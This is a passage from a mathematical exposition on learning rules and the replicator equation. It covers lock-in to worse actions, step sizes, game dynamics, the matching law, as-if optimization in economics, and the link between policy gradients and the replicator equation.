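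### How often the worse action wins

A standard approximation gives the chance of lock-in when payoffs are nearly equal and steps are small. It treats the learner's probability of choosing an action as a diffusion, a continuous random motion with a given average speed and variance.

Let p be the current probability of the better action, g the gap between the two average payoffs, and v the average squared payoff, which is nearly the same for both actions. On each trial, p changes by αg p(1 − p) on average, and the variance of the change is about α²v p(1 − p). Let φ(p) be the chance that the learner eventually settles on the better action. On average, one more trial leaves this chance unchanged, so the effects of the average movement and of the variance on φ must cancel:

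αg p(1 − p) φ′(p) + ½ α²v p(1 − p) φ″(p) = 0

The factor p(1 − p) drops out. Since φ is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, the solution is

φ(p) = (1 − e^(−cp)) / (1 − e^(−c)), where c = 2g/(αv)

This formula has the same form as one Motoo Kimura derived in 1962 for the probability of fixation in population genetics. Fixation means that one variant of a gene spreads until every member of a finite population carries it. In the simplest model, with N individuals who each carry one copy of the gene, the only difference is that c equals 2Ng, where g is the variant's reproductive advantage. A learner therefore behaves like a population of about 1/(αv) individuals. A learner with large steps can settle on the wrong action because chance affects which actions it takes early on, much as a harmful variant can take over a small population because chance affects which individuals reproduce.

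The next table shows the approximation for a learner that starts out choosing each of two actions with probability one half, where the average payoffs are 0.525 and 0.475. In one version, each action always gives its average payoff. In the other, the payoff on each trial is either 1 or 0, which doubles v from about 0.25 to about 0.5.

| Step size | Equivalent population, steady payoffs | Worse action wins | Equivalent population, payoffs of 1 or 0 | Worse action wins |
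|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 27% | 10 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 12% | 20 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 0.005% | 100 | 0.7% |

Both versions have the same replicator equation, but at a step size of 0.02, the learner is more than a hundred times as likely to lock in to the worse action with the variable payoffs.

Adding a constant to every payoff also leaves the replicator equation unchanged, but it changes how often the learner settles on the worse action. If the payoffs are 1 and 0.95 instead of 0.525 and 0.475, v nearly quadruples, and at a step size of 0.1 the learner settles on the worse action about 37 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent. If the payoffs are 0.05 and 0, the learner never settles on the worse action, because taking it leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

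The learner is also more likely to settle on the wrong action when the better one starts with a low probability. Suppose the better action starts at 0.01 and the payoffs are 0.525 and 0.475. Under the replicator equation, its probability still approaches 1, after a delay. With a step size of 0.1, the learner settles on the better action in about 4 per cent of runs. To reach 98 per cent, it would need a step size of about 0.001.

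These percentages are calculated using the approximation and have not been proved. The proved bounds are much wider. For payoffs of 1 or 0 and a step size of 0.02, the formulas of Lamberton and colleagues put the chance that the worse action wins between 2 × 10⁻³² and 44 per cent.

### Slower learning and shrinking steps

Learning slowly enough makes the probability of locking in to a worse action as small as one likes. Oyarzun and Sarin credit an early result of this kind to Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar's *Bounds on the Convergence Probabilities of Learning Automata* (1976), which considered a class of monotone rules in environments where each action has two possible outcomes. Oyarzun and Sarin extended it to any payoffs within a bounded range and to rules that keep more information than the choice probabilities.

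Their proof relies on a function of the best action's probability that equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and whose average never falls from one trial to the next. Since that probability ends at 0 or 1, the function's final average equals the chance of ending with the best action, which must therefore be at least the function's starting value. Oyarzun and Sarin use a function with the same exponential form as φ, except close to 0 and 1. Making the rule ten times slower allows an exponent ten times as large, which brings the guaranteed chance closer to 1. M. Frank Norman had earlier used exponential functions in this way to bound the chance of error under the reward-inaction scheme with two actions.

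Smaller steps make a learner less likely to settle on the wrong action, but they also make it learn more slowly. Under the diffusion approximation, a learner that starts with probability one half on each action and faces steady payoffs of 0.525 and 0.475 needs a step size of about 0.044 to keep the chance of error at 1 per cent. At the replicator equation's speed, it then takes about 2,100 trials to reach a probability of 0.99 for the better action. If the gap between the payoffs is ten times smaller, the learner needs about 210,000 trials, because the step size must be ten times smaller and the equation takes ten times as long at any given step size.

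A learner can also start with large steps and shrink them over time. The steps must still add up to infinity, or the learner may stop moving before it settles on an action. They must also shrink fast enough that a learner stuck on the worse action keeps returning to the better one. Lamberton and colleagues analysed steps of the form C/(n + C) on trial n, for actions that pay 1 or 0. During a long run of the worse action, which succeeds with probability w, the probability of choosing the better action shrinks roughly like n^(−Cw). If Cw is greater than 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, as they do with constant steps, and the learner may never try the better action again. If Cw is at most 1, the sum is infinite and the run must end. Lamberton and colleagues proved that the learner always ends up with the better action if Cw is at most 1, and can settle on the worse one otherwise. The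 step size 1/(n + 1), which has C = 1, is therefore safe whatever the success rates.

A learner can still lock in to the worse action when its steps shrink to zero. The theory of such processes usually requires the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. Steps that shrink like n to the power −0.7 meet this condition but still allow lock-in. According to *On ergodic two-armed bandits* (2009), psychologists and engineers first defined the rule some thirty years before it was proved that the rule can always find the better action.

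Learning with the safe steps can be very slow. With steps of 1/(n + 1), the replicator equation's time grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. For success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a learner following the equation would need about 150,000 trials to raise its probability of choosing the better action from 0.5 to 0.99, compared with about 115 trials at a constant step size of 0.1. For success rates of 0.525 and 0.475, it would need about 10⁴⁰ trials with the decreasing steps. A small constant step is often the better choice, despite a small chance of settling on the wrong action.

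Roth and Erev's rule shrinks its steps automatically, because its total score keeps growing. Suppose both actions start with a score of 1 and the worse one always pays 0.5. The chance that the learner takes only the worse action on the first n trials is

6 / ((n + 2)(n + 3))

This chance is 3.8 per cent after 10 trials and 0.06 per cent after 100, and it goes to zero. For the Cross learner above, the corresponding chance never falls below 28.9 per cent. The two differ because the Roth–Erev learner's probability of trying the better action shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of these probabilities is infinite.

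Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, studied the long-run behaviour of this rule. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit Beggs with proving that a single learner who uses it cannot converge to an inferior action. They also found a version of this result in medical statistics. Durham and co-authors proposed a clinical trial in 1998 in which draws from the urn that represents Roth and Erev's rule decide each patient's treatment, with a success counting as a payoff of 1 and a failure as 0. They proved that in the limit only the most successful treatment remains in use.

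Hopkins and Posch point out that several earlier papers reached correct conclusions about Roth and Erev's rule by applying theorems that do not hold at the edge of the range, where some probabilities are zero. Their counterexample, a variant by the economist Brian Arthur, shows that following the replicator equation on average does not prevent a learner from settling on the wrong action. Arthur rescaled the scores after every trial so that their total is nC, and the rule's expected motion still follows the equation, with steps proportional to 1/n. But if one action always pays 2 and the other 1, and C is below 1, the learner can lock in to the action that pays 1. As before, this is because the probability of the better action shrinks like n to the power −1/C during a run of the worse one, and the sum of these probabilities is finite.

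Lock-in can be a problem even for a learner that has found the best action. Narendra and Thathachar note that if payoffs change slowly, a learner using a scheme that allows lock-in tends to settle on one action and lose its ability to switch. The reward-penalty scheme avoids this problem, but it never settles fully on the best action.

### Lock-in in games

Hopkins and Posch report a result of Börgers and Sarin that players with constant step sizes can settle permanently on a combination of actions that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two Cross learners play the Stag Hunt from the first section, with payoffs divided by four, a step size of 1 and starting probabilities of one half. The chance that one of them hunts stag on every trial while the other always hunts hare is nearly 8 per cent. The lone stag hunter then earns 0.25 per trial forever, although hunting hare would earn 0.75.

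The order of the limits also matters in games such as Matching Pennies. Suppose the winner of each round earns 0.75 and the loser 0.25. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle endlessly. But two Cross learners with any constant step size are certain to eventually settle on one side of the coin each, by the same argument as for one learner, because every payoff is above zero. One player then loses every round and never tries the other side.

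Roth and Erev's rule avoids such outcomes. Hopkins and Posch proved that if every action starts with a positive score and payoffs are always positive, the players' choices have zero probability of converging to a combination that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, they also have zero probability of converging to an equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator equation, meaning that some small deviations from it grow exponentially. Beggs proved that in two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game, the most that each player can guarantee.

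Learners who see the payoff every action would have given do not settle on one action merely by chance. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2018) studied such learners using softmax and updating their scores after every batch of N rounds. A larger batch reflects the opponent's choice probabilities more accurately, so N plays the role of population size in evolution.

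In the Hawk–Dove game, two players each choose whether to fight (hawk) or give way (dove). A hawk facing a dove gets 1 and the dove gets 0, two doves get 0.5 each, and two hawks lose 0.5 each. If both players start with the same probability of playing hawk, both probabilities converge to one half under the replicator equation. In the simulations, sampling errors made these probabilities slightly different, the difference grew, and one player became a hawk and the other a dove. The time this took increased only with the logarithm of the batch size N. At a step size of 0.01, a batch a hundred times larger makes the initial difference about ten times smaller, and the players then need about 900 more updates to separate.

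The same happens with two evolving populations, one for each side. But in a single population, the even mix is stable, and the time to fixation grows exponentially with the population's size. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues conclude that evolution can reach fixation through random drift alone, while their learners reach it only if the equation without noise also leads to pure strategies. When the players discounted old payoffs enough, they kept fluctuating around the even mix.

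The learners differ because they receive different information. A learner who sees all the payoffs keeps learning about an action it has stopped taking. A learner who uses exponential weights and sees only the chosen action's payoff can still settle permanently on the worse action, even with the correction that divides each payoff by the action's probability. During a run of the worse action, each trial multiplies the odds of trying the other action by at most e^(−αr), so the probabilities of trying the other action again have a finite sum.

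### Steps that overshoot

Finite steps can also cause trouble without any randomness. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the replicator equation for two players circles around the equilibrium, at which each plays all three actions equally often. An exponential-weights learner that sees its exact average payoffs moves in the direction of the circle at its current position, but in a straight line, so it ends up slightly outside the circle. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues calculated how small deviations from the equilibrium change from one update to the next. With step size α and no forgetting, each update multiplies their size by

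√(1 + α²/3)

which is always greater than one. At a step size of 0.1, the deviation doubles about every 417 updates, or nearly four times around the equilibrium. At 0.01 it takes about 38 times around. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never stop it, so here too the long-run behaviour differs from the equation's at every step size. A little forgetting does stop it. At a step size of 0.1, the players return to the equilibrium if each update reduces old scores by more than about 0.17 per cent.

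In other games, only large steps cause problems. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three rules that all have the replicator equation as their limit: reproduction in separate generations, imitation of better-paid individuals, and exponential weights. They applied them to a population choosing between two options that pay less the more people choose them, such as two roads. The replicator equation always leads to the equilibrium, and so does reproduction at any step size. Imitation may converge, move away from the equilibrium or become chaotic, depending on the payoffs and the step size. Exponential weights becomes unstable, and usually chaotic, once the steps are large enough.

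Suppose each road's payoff equals the share of drivers on the other road, and 60 per cent start on the first road. With a step size of 6, the reproduction rule brings the first road's share to 53 per cent, close to the equilibrium of one half. Exponential weights overshoots to 31 per cent and then to 81 per cent. The reproduction rule is more stable because it divides the change by one plus the step size times the average payoff, which reduces large steps the most. In this example, exponential weights is stable near the equilibrium for step sizes below 4.

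## What the replicator equation maximizes and what it does not

Economists often predict behaviour by assuming that people act as if they were maximizing something, without claiming that anyone does the calculation. This is called as-if optimization. A learner who follows Cross's rule does not plan or compare alternatives, but we can use the replicator equation to check whether the learner still behaves as a maximizer would. The equation leaves out lock-in, so it describes learners whose steps are small enough to make lock-in unlikely. Its payoff is whatever quantity the rule responds to, which may be utility rather than money.

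### Fixed payoffs

If each action's payoff is fixed, the learner's average payoff ū changes only because its choice probabilities do:

dū/dt = u₁ dp₁/dt + … + uₙ dpₙ/dt = p₁u₁(u₁ − ū) + … + pₙuₙ(uₙ − ū)

The terms pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) add up to zero, so subtracting ū times their sum changes nothing and leaves

dū/dt = p₁(u₁ − ū)² + … + pₙ(uₙ − ū)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the payoffs across actions, weighted by the choice probabilities. It is never negative, so the average payoff never falls. Biologists know this as a simple case of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. In the first section's example with three types, the variance is 0.0304, so average fitness rises from 0.36 to about 0.363 in a tenth of a unit of time.

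The average payoff rises fastest when the learner divides its choices among actions that pay very different amounts. A learner that almost always takes the same action improves slowly, even if that action is a bad one. The exact path shows how slowly. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ grows at the rate uᵢ − uⱼ, so

pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0) exp(uᵢt) / Z(t)

where Z(t) is the sum of pⱼ(0) exp(uⱼt) over all the actions. Take a learner that starts with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for actions that pay 0.5 and 0.6. The odds are 49 to 1 against the better action, and their logarithm falls by 0.1 per unit of time. The two actions become equally likely after ln 49 / 0.1 = 38.9 units, or about 3,900 trials at a step size of 0.01. By then the average payoff has risen only from 0.502 to 0.55.

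In the long run this learner maximizes its average payoff. At any earlier time t, its probabilities maximize something else:

average payoff − (1/t) × divergence from the starting probabilities

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a list of probabilities q and a reference list p, it is the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero if the lists are the same and positive otherwise. To see that p(t) is the maximizer, multiply the expression by t and evaluate it for any list q. The result is the sum of qᵢ [uᵢt − ln(qᵢ/pᵢ(0))]. Since pᵢ(0) exp(uᵢt) equals Z(t) pᵢ(t), this sum is

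ln Z(t) − (the divergence of q from p(t))

The first term is the same for every q, and the second is smallest when q = p(t). The table compares three lists for the learner above at t = 38.9.

| Probabilities | Average payoff | Divergence from the start | Payoff minus divergence/38.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.502 | 0 | 0.502 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.550 | 1.273 | 0.517 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.600 | 3.912 | 0.499 |

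The learner therefore behaves as if it were maximizing an objective that penalizes departures from its old habits, although Cross's rule contains no such penalty. This is a much weaker claim than that the learner maximizes its payoff, because the objective also changes over time and differs between learners with different starting points.

The divergence also explains why the learner never chooses an action that starts with zero probability, however high its payoff. Any distribution that gives the action positive probability has infinite divergence from the starting distribution, and the penalty stays infinite however small the weight 1/t becomes.

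### Payoffs that fall with use

An angler divides the days between a pond and a river. The river always yields 0.2. The pond yields 1 − p, where p is the probability of fishing there, because frequent fishing depletes it. (The fish recover quickly compared with the angler's learning, so the catch depends only on the current value of p.) The replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(0.8 − p)

and p settles at 0.8.

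| Probability of the pond | Pond yields | River yields | Average catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

An angler who starts at the best division, p = 0.4, catches three times as much at the pond as at the river, and so starts fishing at the pond more often. The average catch then falls from 0.36 to 0.20, the same as from fishing only at the river. Raising p has two effects on the average catch. It moves days to the better spot, which adds 0.8 − p per unit of probability, and it lowers the catch on every day at the pond, which subtracts p. The two effects cancel at p = 0.4, but the angler keeps raising p past that point because they respond only to the first effect.

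This resting point satisfies the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in the early 1960s. Under the matching law, the share of an animal's choices that go to an option equals the share of its rewards that come from that option. At p = 0.8, the angler spends 80 per cent of the days at the pond and catches 0.16 of the average 0.20 there, which is also 80 per cent. The same holds at every rest point of the replicator equation with a positive average payoff, as one can see by rearranging it:

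dpᵢ/dt = ū × (pᵢuᵢ/ū − pᵢ)

The first term in the bracket is the action's share of the total payoff, and the second is its share of the choices.

*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) cites evidence for the law in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. But most studies find that animals choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts, which often reduces their reward. Researchers still use versions of the law to model the choices of mice, as in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026).

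Herrnstein and William Vaughan later proposed melioration, a process that would lead to matching. In melioration, behaviour shifts towards the option with the higher local rate of reward, which is the reward obtained from an option divided by the time spent on it. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) gives the short derivation. If time and rewards are in the same ratio for two options, both yield the same reward per unit of time, so an animal that always moves to the option with the higher rate will tend towards matching. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* (Zschache, 2016) explains that Vaughan and Herrnstein wrote the process as a differential equation in which the probability of the first option changes at a rate f(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the local rates and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. The replicator equation for two actions always changes this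 probability in the same direction as melioration does, but its speed also depends on the current probabilities.

A learner that tries to maximize reward but ignores how its own behaviour changes the rewards will, if it settles, obey the matching law. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved this without assuming any particular learning rule. A change in behaviour alters the average reward both by moving choices between options at their present rewards and by changing the rewards themselves. If a procedure ignores the second effect and stops when the first is zero, no small shift between the options in use would change the average at present rewards. Those options must therefore all yield the same average reward, as the matching law requires.

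In their example, the first option pays 1 if the previous choice was the second option, and 0 otherwise. The second option pays 0.2 after the first and 0.4 after itself. A learner that takes the first option with probability p, regardless of its last choice, averages 1 − p each time it takes the first option and 0.4 − 0.2p each time it takes the second. Matching requires p = 0.75 and earns an average of 0.25 per choice, while p = 0.25 would earn 0.45. In simulations, melioration and three other rules settled at the matching point. A Q-learner that explored very little came to choose only the second option, which earns 0.4.

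Strict alternation would earn 0.6, but a learner with a single fixed probability cannot alternate. If a learner has separate choice probabilities for each relevant recent history, its payoffs after one history no longer depend on how it behaves after the others. Sakai and Fukai show that matching and maximizing then agree, unless the learner gets stuck at a local optimum. In a harder task, their simulated learners earned the highest possible average when they tracked their last two choices, and less when they tracked one or none. The shortfall therefore depends on what the learner conditions its choices on, as well as on its learning rule.

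The matching law differs from the probability matching of the reward-penalty learner described earlier. With fixed success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, that learner takes the better action 70 per cent of the time but gets 84 per cent of its rewards from it, which violates the matching law. With fixed, unequal payoffs, only a learner that always takes the same action satisfies the law.

Probability matching can also be optimal when the objective is a lineage's long-run growth. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) derives this result for a lineage whose members all face the same random conditions in each generation, and in which those that take the unrewarded action leave no copies. If the first of two actions is the rewarded one with probability s and a fraction f of the lineage takes it, long-run growth depends on s ln f + (1 − s) ln(1 − f), which is largest at f = s. A lineage whose members all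 took the likelier action would die out the first time that action went unrewarded. When unrewarded actions still leave some copies, matching is generally no longer optimal. In one example with a reward frequency of 0.8, the best fraction is 0.889, and matching instead reduces logarithmic growth by 0.017 per generation.

### Games in which payoffs fall or play cycles

In a game, a player's payoffs change because the other players are learning too, but two general results still support the as-if view. First, the probability of a strictly dominated action goes to zero. An action is strictly dominated if another action has a higher payoff whatever the other players do. If the difference is always at least d, the ratio of the dominated action's probability to the other's shrinks at least as fast as exp(−dt). Second, if every action starts with positive probability and the players' probabilities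 converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. At any other limit, some action would have a higher payoff than its player's average, so its probability would keep growing exponentially instead of converging.

Neither result rules out the players becoming worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Norman uses, each player earns 0.4 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 0.5 and the cooperator 0.1. Defecting therefore earns a player 0.1 more than cooperating whatever the other does, so it is strictly dominant. Two players who start out cooperating with probability 0.9 earn 0.38 each on average. After 22 units of time they cooperate half the time and earn 0.30, and their earnings then approach 0.20. Their earnings fall because a player who switches to defecting gains 0.1 but reduces the other's payoff by 0.3.

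Zschache simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with random payoffs, played by 10,000 pairs of meliorating learners and 10,000 pairs that used Roth and Erev's rule. After 1,000 choices, both players were defecting in most pairs of each kind.

The Hawk–Dove game gives a similar result in a single evolving population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses a version in which two doves earn 1 each, two hawks lose 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove earns 2 while the dove earns nothing. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, with an average payoff of 0.5. A population of only doves would earn twice as much, but a hawk among them would earn 2, so hawks would spread.

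If two players always receive the same payoff, their average payoff rises. Its rate of increase is the sum of two variances, one for each player, by the same algebra as for fixed payoffs. They may still not reach the best outcome. Suppose both earn 1 if they both choose A, 0.5 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each starts by choosing A with probability 0.2, A earns 0.2 on average and B earns 0.4, so both end up choosing B and earn half of what they could.

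Games with identical payoffs are potential games, in which a single function reflects every player's gain from changing strategy. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue that evolution is exactly analogous to optimization only in narrow classes of games such as these. In other games, the changes at each moment favour the types currently doing well, but these changes need not add up to lasting improvement.

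Rock-Paper-Scissors is a clear case. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If two learners start with the same probabilities, they remain equal in the small-step limit, and one set of three equations describes both. Rock then earns the probability of scissors minus the probability of paper, and similarly for the other two actions. The three payoffs add up to zero, and so does the average payoff, because the players are identical and one's gain is the other's loss. The logarithm of the product of the three probabilities changes at the rate

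u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 3ū = 0

so the product stays constant. (Adding 1 to every payoff and halving the result fits the game to Cross's rule and only halves the speed.)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* solves the replicator equation numerically, starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, whose product is 0.035. After 50,000 small steps, the product was 0.034995, and the probabilities had been moving around a closed curve. The learners never reach the equilibrium, where each action has probability one third and the product would be 0.037. Because the path returns to its starting point, no function of the probabilities can increase all the way along it. The learners therefore cannot be steadily increasing any such function towards a maximum, whether or not it involves payoffs.

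The average payoff is zero at every point, including the equilibrium, so a record of payoffs would not reveal the cycle. A better test is exploitability, the amount an opponent could win by playing the best reply. At the starting point above, an opponent who always played paper would win 0.15 per round on average, whereas no opponent could win anything on average at the equilibrium.

### Best replies to the past

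The maximization problem for fixed payoffs has a counterpart that covers games as well. When payoffs change over time, the total payoff that action i would have earned so far takes the place of uᵢt in the solution. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, used this to show that a player's probabilities at time t are an approximate best reply to the average payoffs up to that time. In exact terms, they maximize

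average payoff at past average rates − (1/t) × divergence from the starting probabilities

The approximation improves as t grows, and it holds whether the payoffs come from nature, other learners or any other kind of player. With two players, an action's average past payoff equals what it would earn against the opponent's average past strategy. The player thus comes to resemble someone who assumes that the opponent will keep playing that average strategy. Game theorists had studied this assumption since 1951 as fictitious play.

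The time average of a player's past strategies, X, moves towards the current probabilities p, which are an approximate best reply, at the rate (p − X)/t. This is the best-reply dynamics, apart from a vanishing error and a change in the time scale. In that model, a small fraction of a population switches at each moment to the best reply against everyone else. If the time averages converge in a two-player game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. They do so in Matching Pennies and ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, even though the probabilities themselves circle around the equilibrium forever.

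In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where losses are large compared with wins, the theorem doesn't determine whether the time averages approach the equilibrium or a triangular cycle. Hofbauer and colleagues also cite a three-player counterexample in which the time average of a cycle is not an equilibrium.

The replicator equation also puts a bound on how much a player can regret. Dividing it by pₖ and integrating over time gives

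total payoff of action k − total payoff received = ln(pₖ(t)/pₖ(0)) ≤ ln(1/pₖ(0))

No matter how the opponents behave, the player never falls more than ln(1/pₖ(0)) behind what action k would have earned. For an action with initial probability 0.02, this bound is 3.9 however long play continues, so the player's shortfall per unit of time goes to zero. The guarantee does not cover actions with initial probability zero.

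This comparison takes the payoffs as they occurred. The angler at p = 0.8 has no reason for regret, because the pond and the river both yield 0.2. Two players who defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no reason for regret either, because cooperating alone would have given each a lower payoff. The equation maximizes only in the sense that a learner following it responds well to payoffs taken as given. A learner can fully meet this standard while its own choices, or its opponents' responses to them, lower all the payoffs it faces.

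The standard is also weak because it compares a player only with players who always take one action. A stricter test is whether a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. Hofbauer and colleagues point to a game in which the replicator equation fails this test.

### The as-if argument in economics

Economists used selection to defend the assumption of maximizing behaviour long before anyone connected learning rules with the replicator equation. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a firm facing uncertainty cannot use profit maximization as a guide, because each choice has a range of possible profits, but that an economist can still predict which firms will survive. In his example, thousands of travellers choose roads out of Chicago at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows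 which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though none of the travellers had any foresight.

Alchian qualified this argument by noting that firms survive by making positive profits, not necessarily the highest possible ones, and need only do better than their actual competitors. Selection also works only on actions that someone has tried, as in the replicator equation.

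In 1953, Milton Friedman argued for a stronger conclusion, that firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of moving balls. Firms that happen to maximize returns prosper, and the others lose resources. He thought economists should judge the hypothesis by its predictions, not by whether managers really make such calculations.

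The replicator equation supports Friedman's conclusion when payoffs are fixed, the best action is in use from the start, and there is enough time. Alchian doubted that these conditions hold in economic life. He compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. The two players who both choose B in the coordination game are stuck in the same way, because either would lose by switching alone. Alchian added that if the environment keeps changing, an individual cannot even compare the results of different actions, and trial and error becomes a matter of survival or death.

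In *On the Relevance of Learning and Evolution to Economic Theory* (1996), published a year before his theorem with Sarin, Tilman Börgers interprets rationality as a hypothesis about observable behaviour, namely that people act as though they were solving some optimization problem, consciously or not. He finds the evidence mixed, since people act rationally in some situations but not in others. He values research on learning and evolution because it can explain what distinguishes these situations. He criticizes the field for concentrating instead on which equilibrium players will reach, a question he considers less urgent and harder to answer.

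Börgers also objects that economists rely too heavily on models from biology. Firms and consumers do not reproduce, so an evolutionary model in economics must represent some process of learning or imitation. The most popular models represent only very special learning rules, and many equally plausible rules do not match them. His own theorem is open to the same objection, because a result about the replicator equation applies to people only if they learn by a rule that leads to that equation, and some rules, such as the reward-penalty scheme, do not.

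Some economists and philosophers avoid claims about individual learners. Finestone (2022), in *Darwinian rational expectations*, treats rationality as a property of markets to defend the assumption that people make no systematic forecasting errors. This defence does not require individuals to understand the economy or learn statistically.

Even when every participant behaves like a maximizer, others may want to prevent the outcome. In Norman's simulations, the two firms introduced earlier use Cross's rule to choose among 16 pricing rules for a repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Cooperating here means keeping prices high, at the expense of consumers. Each pricing rule specifies whether to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Norman proved that a combination of pricing rules is an equilibrium if it remains a rest point of learning as the steps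 shrink and every rule starts with positive probability.

He ran 100 simulations of 50,000 trials at each of three step sizes. At a step size of 1, the firms often ended up with pricing rules that were not in equilibrium. At 0.01, they almost always settled on "grim trigger", the strategy of cooperating until either firm defects and never cooperating again after that. If both firms begin by cooperating, this keeps prices high forever. If their first moves are random, they earn slightly more than a quarter of the extra profit from full collusion.

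The same learning rule leads both firms to defect in the one-shot game, but here the firms choose among rules that respond to each other's past behaviour, and cheating on a grim trigger is unprofitable. Norman's theorem explains why the firms are in equilibrium, but he acknowledges that it does not explain why they reach a collusive equilibrium when competitive ones also exist. When he taxed each pricing rule according to its expected harm to consumers and repeated the simulations with a step size of 0.01, most of the probability moved to the rule that always defects, and the chance that both firms used the grim trigger fell to 1.2 per cent.

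## Policy gradients and the replicator equation

Most reinforcement learning in current AI uses policy gradients. A policy is a learner's set of choice probabilities, and a policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the simplest case, the parameters are one score per action, which softmax converts into probabilities. Training these scores with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step differently from the ordinary gradient, leads exactly to the replicator equation, whereas ordinary gradient training does not.

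### The ordinary gradient

Suppose the score of action i rises by a small amount ε while the other scores stay fixed. Under softmax, pᵢ then rises by ε pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and every other probability pⱼ falls by ε pᵢpⱼ. The average payoff therefore changes by

ε pᵢ [uᵢ − pᵢuᵢ − (the sum of pⱼuⱼ over every action j except i)] = ε pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Gradient training changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average payoff, so in the small-step limit

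dSᵢ/dt = pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but it gives the speed of a score and not of a probability. As with exponential weights, the proportional growth rate of pᵢ is the growth rate of its score minus the average growth rate of all the scores, weighted by the probabilities. This gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − (p₁²(u₁ − ū) + … + pₙ²(uₙ − ū))]

Each excess payoff now has an extra factor of probability, and the subtracted sum keeps the probabilities summing to one. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payoffs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the speeds are −0.032, +0.027 and +0.005, compared with −0.080, +0.072 and +0.008 under the replicator equation. The average payoff still never falls, because it changes at a rate equal to the sum of pᵢ²(uᵢ − ū)². Under the replicator equation, the sum has pᵢ in place of pᵢ².

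With two actions, let p be the probability of the better one and g the difference in payoffs. The better action's score rises at the rate p(1 − p)g and the other's falls at the same rate, so the logarithm of the odds grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)g. The two equations are

replicator equation: dp/dt = p(1 − p) g

ordinary gradient: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² g

At p = 0.5 the gradient learner moves at half the replicator speed. At p = 0.02 it is about 25 times slower than the replicator, and at p = 0.001 about 500 times slower. A larger step size could correct the speed at one of these probabilities, but not at all three. The learner in the previous section started with a probability of 0.02 for an action that paid 0.1 more than the other, and needed 38.9 units of time to choose both equally often. A gradient learner with the same starting probability and payoffs needs about 284.

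Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same formula for the log-odds to forecast which of a language model's behaviours will spread during training. The report calls this formula a "replicator-type equation", but under the replicator equation itself the log-odds would grow at rate g no matter how rare the behaviour was.

### Measuring a step by the change in probabilities

The direction in which the average payoff rises fastest depends on how one measures the length of a step. The ordinary gradient adds up the squared changes in the scores. By that measure, raising a score by 1 is always a step of the same length, although it raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 and a probability of 0.001 only to 0.0027. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, measures how far the probabilities themselves move:

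squared length = (dp₁)²/p₁ + (dp₂)²/p₂ + … + (dpₙ)²/pₙ

Statisticians call this the Fisher metric and game theorists the Shahshahani metric. As *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) explains, it comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small steps, the squared length of a step is twice the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The metric reflects how easily an observer could detect the change. Distinguishing a probability of 0.03 from 0.02 takes roughly a tenth as many trials as distinguishing 0.51 from 0.50, so the first pair is further apart under the metric.

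Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2018), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, derive a family of equations by balancing the gain from a movement against its cost. The gain is the sum of each action's payoff times the rate dᵢ at which its probability changes. If the cost is half the squared length above, the best movement maximizes

u₁d₁ + … + uₙdₙ − ½ (d₁²/p₁ + … + dₙ²/pₙ)

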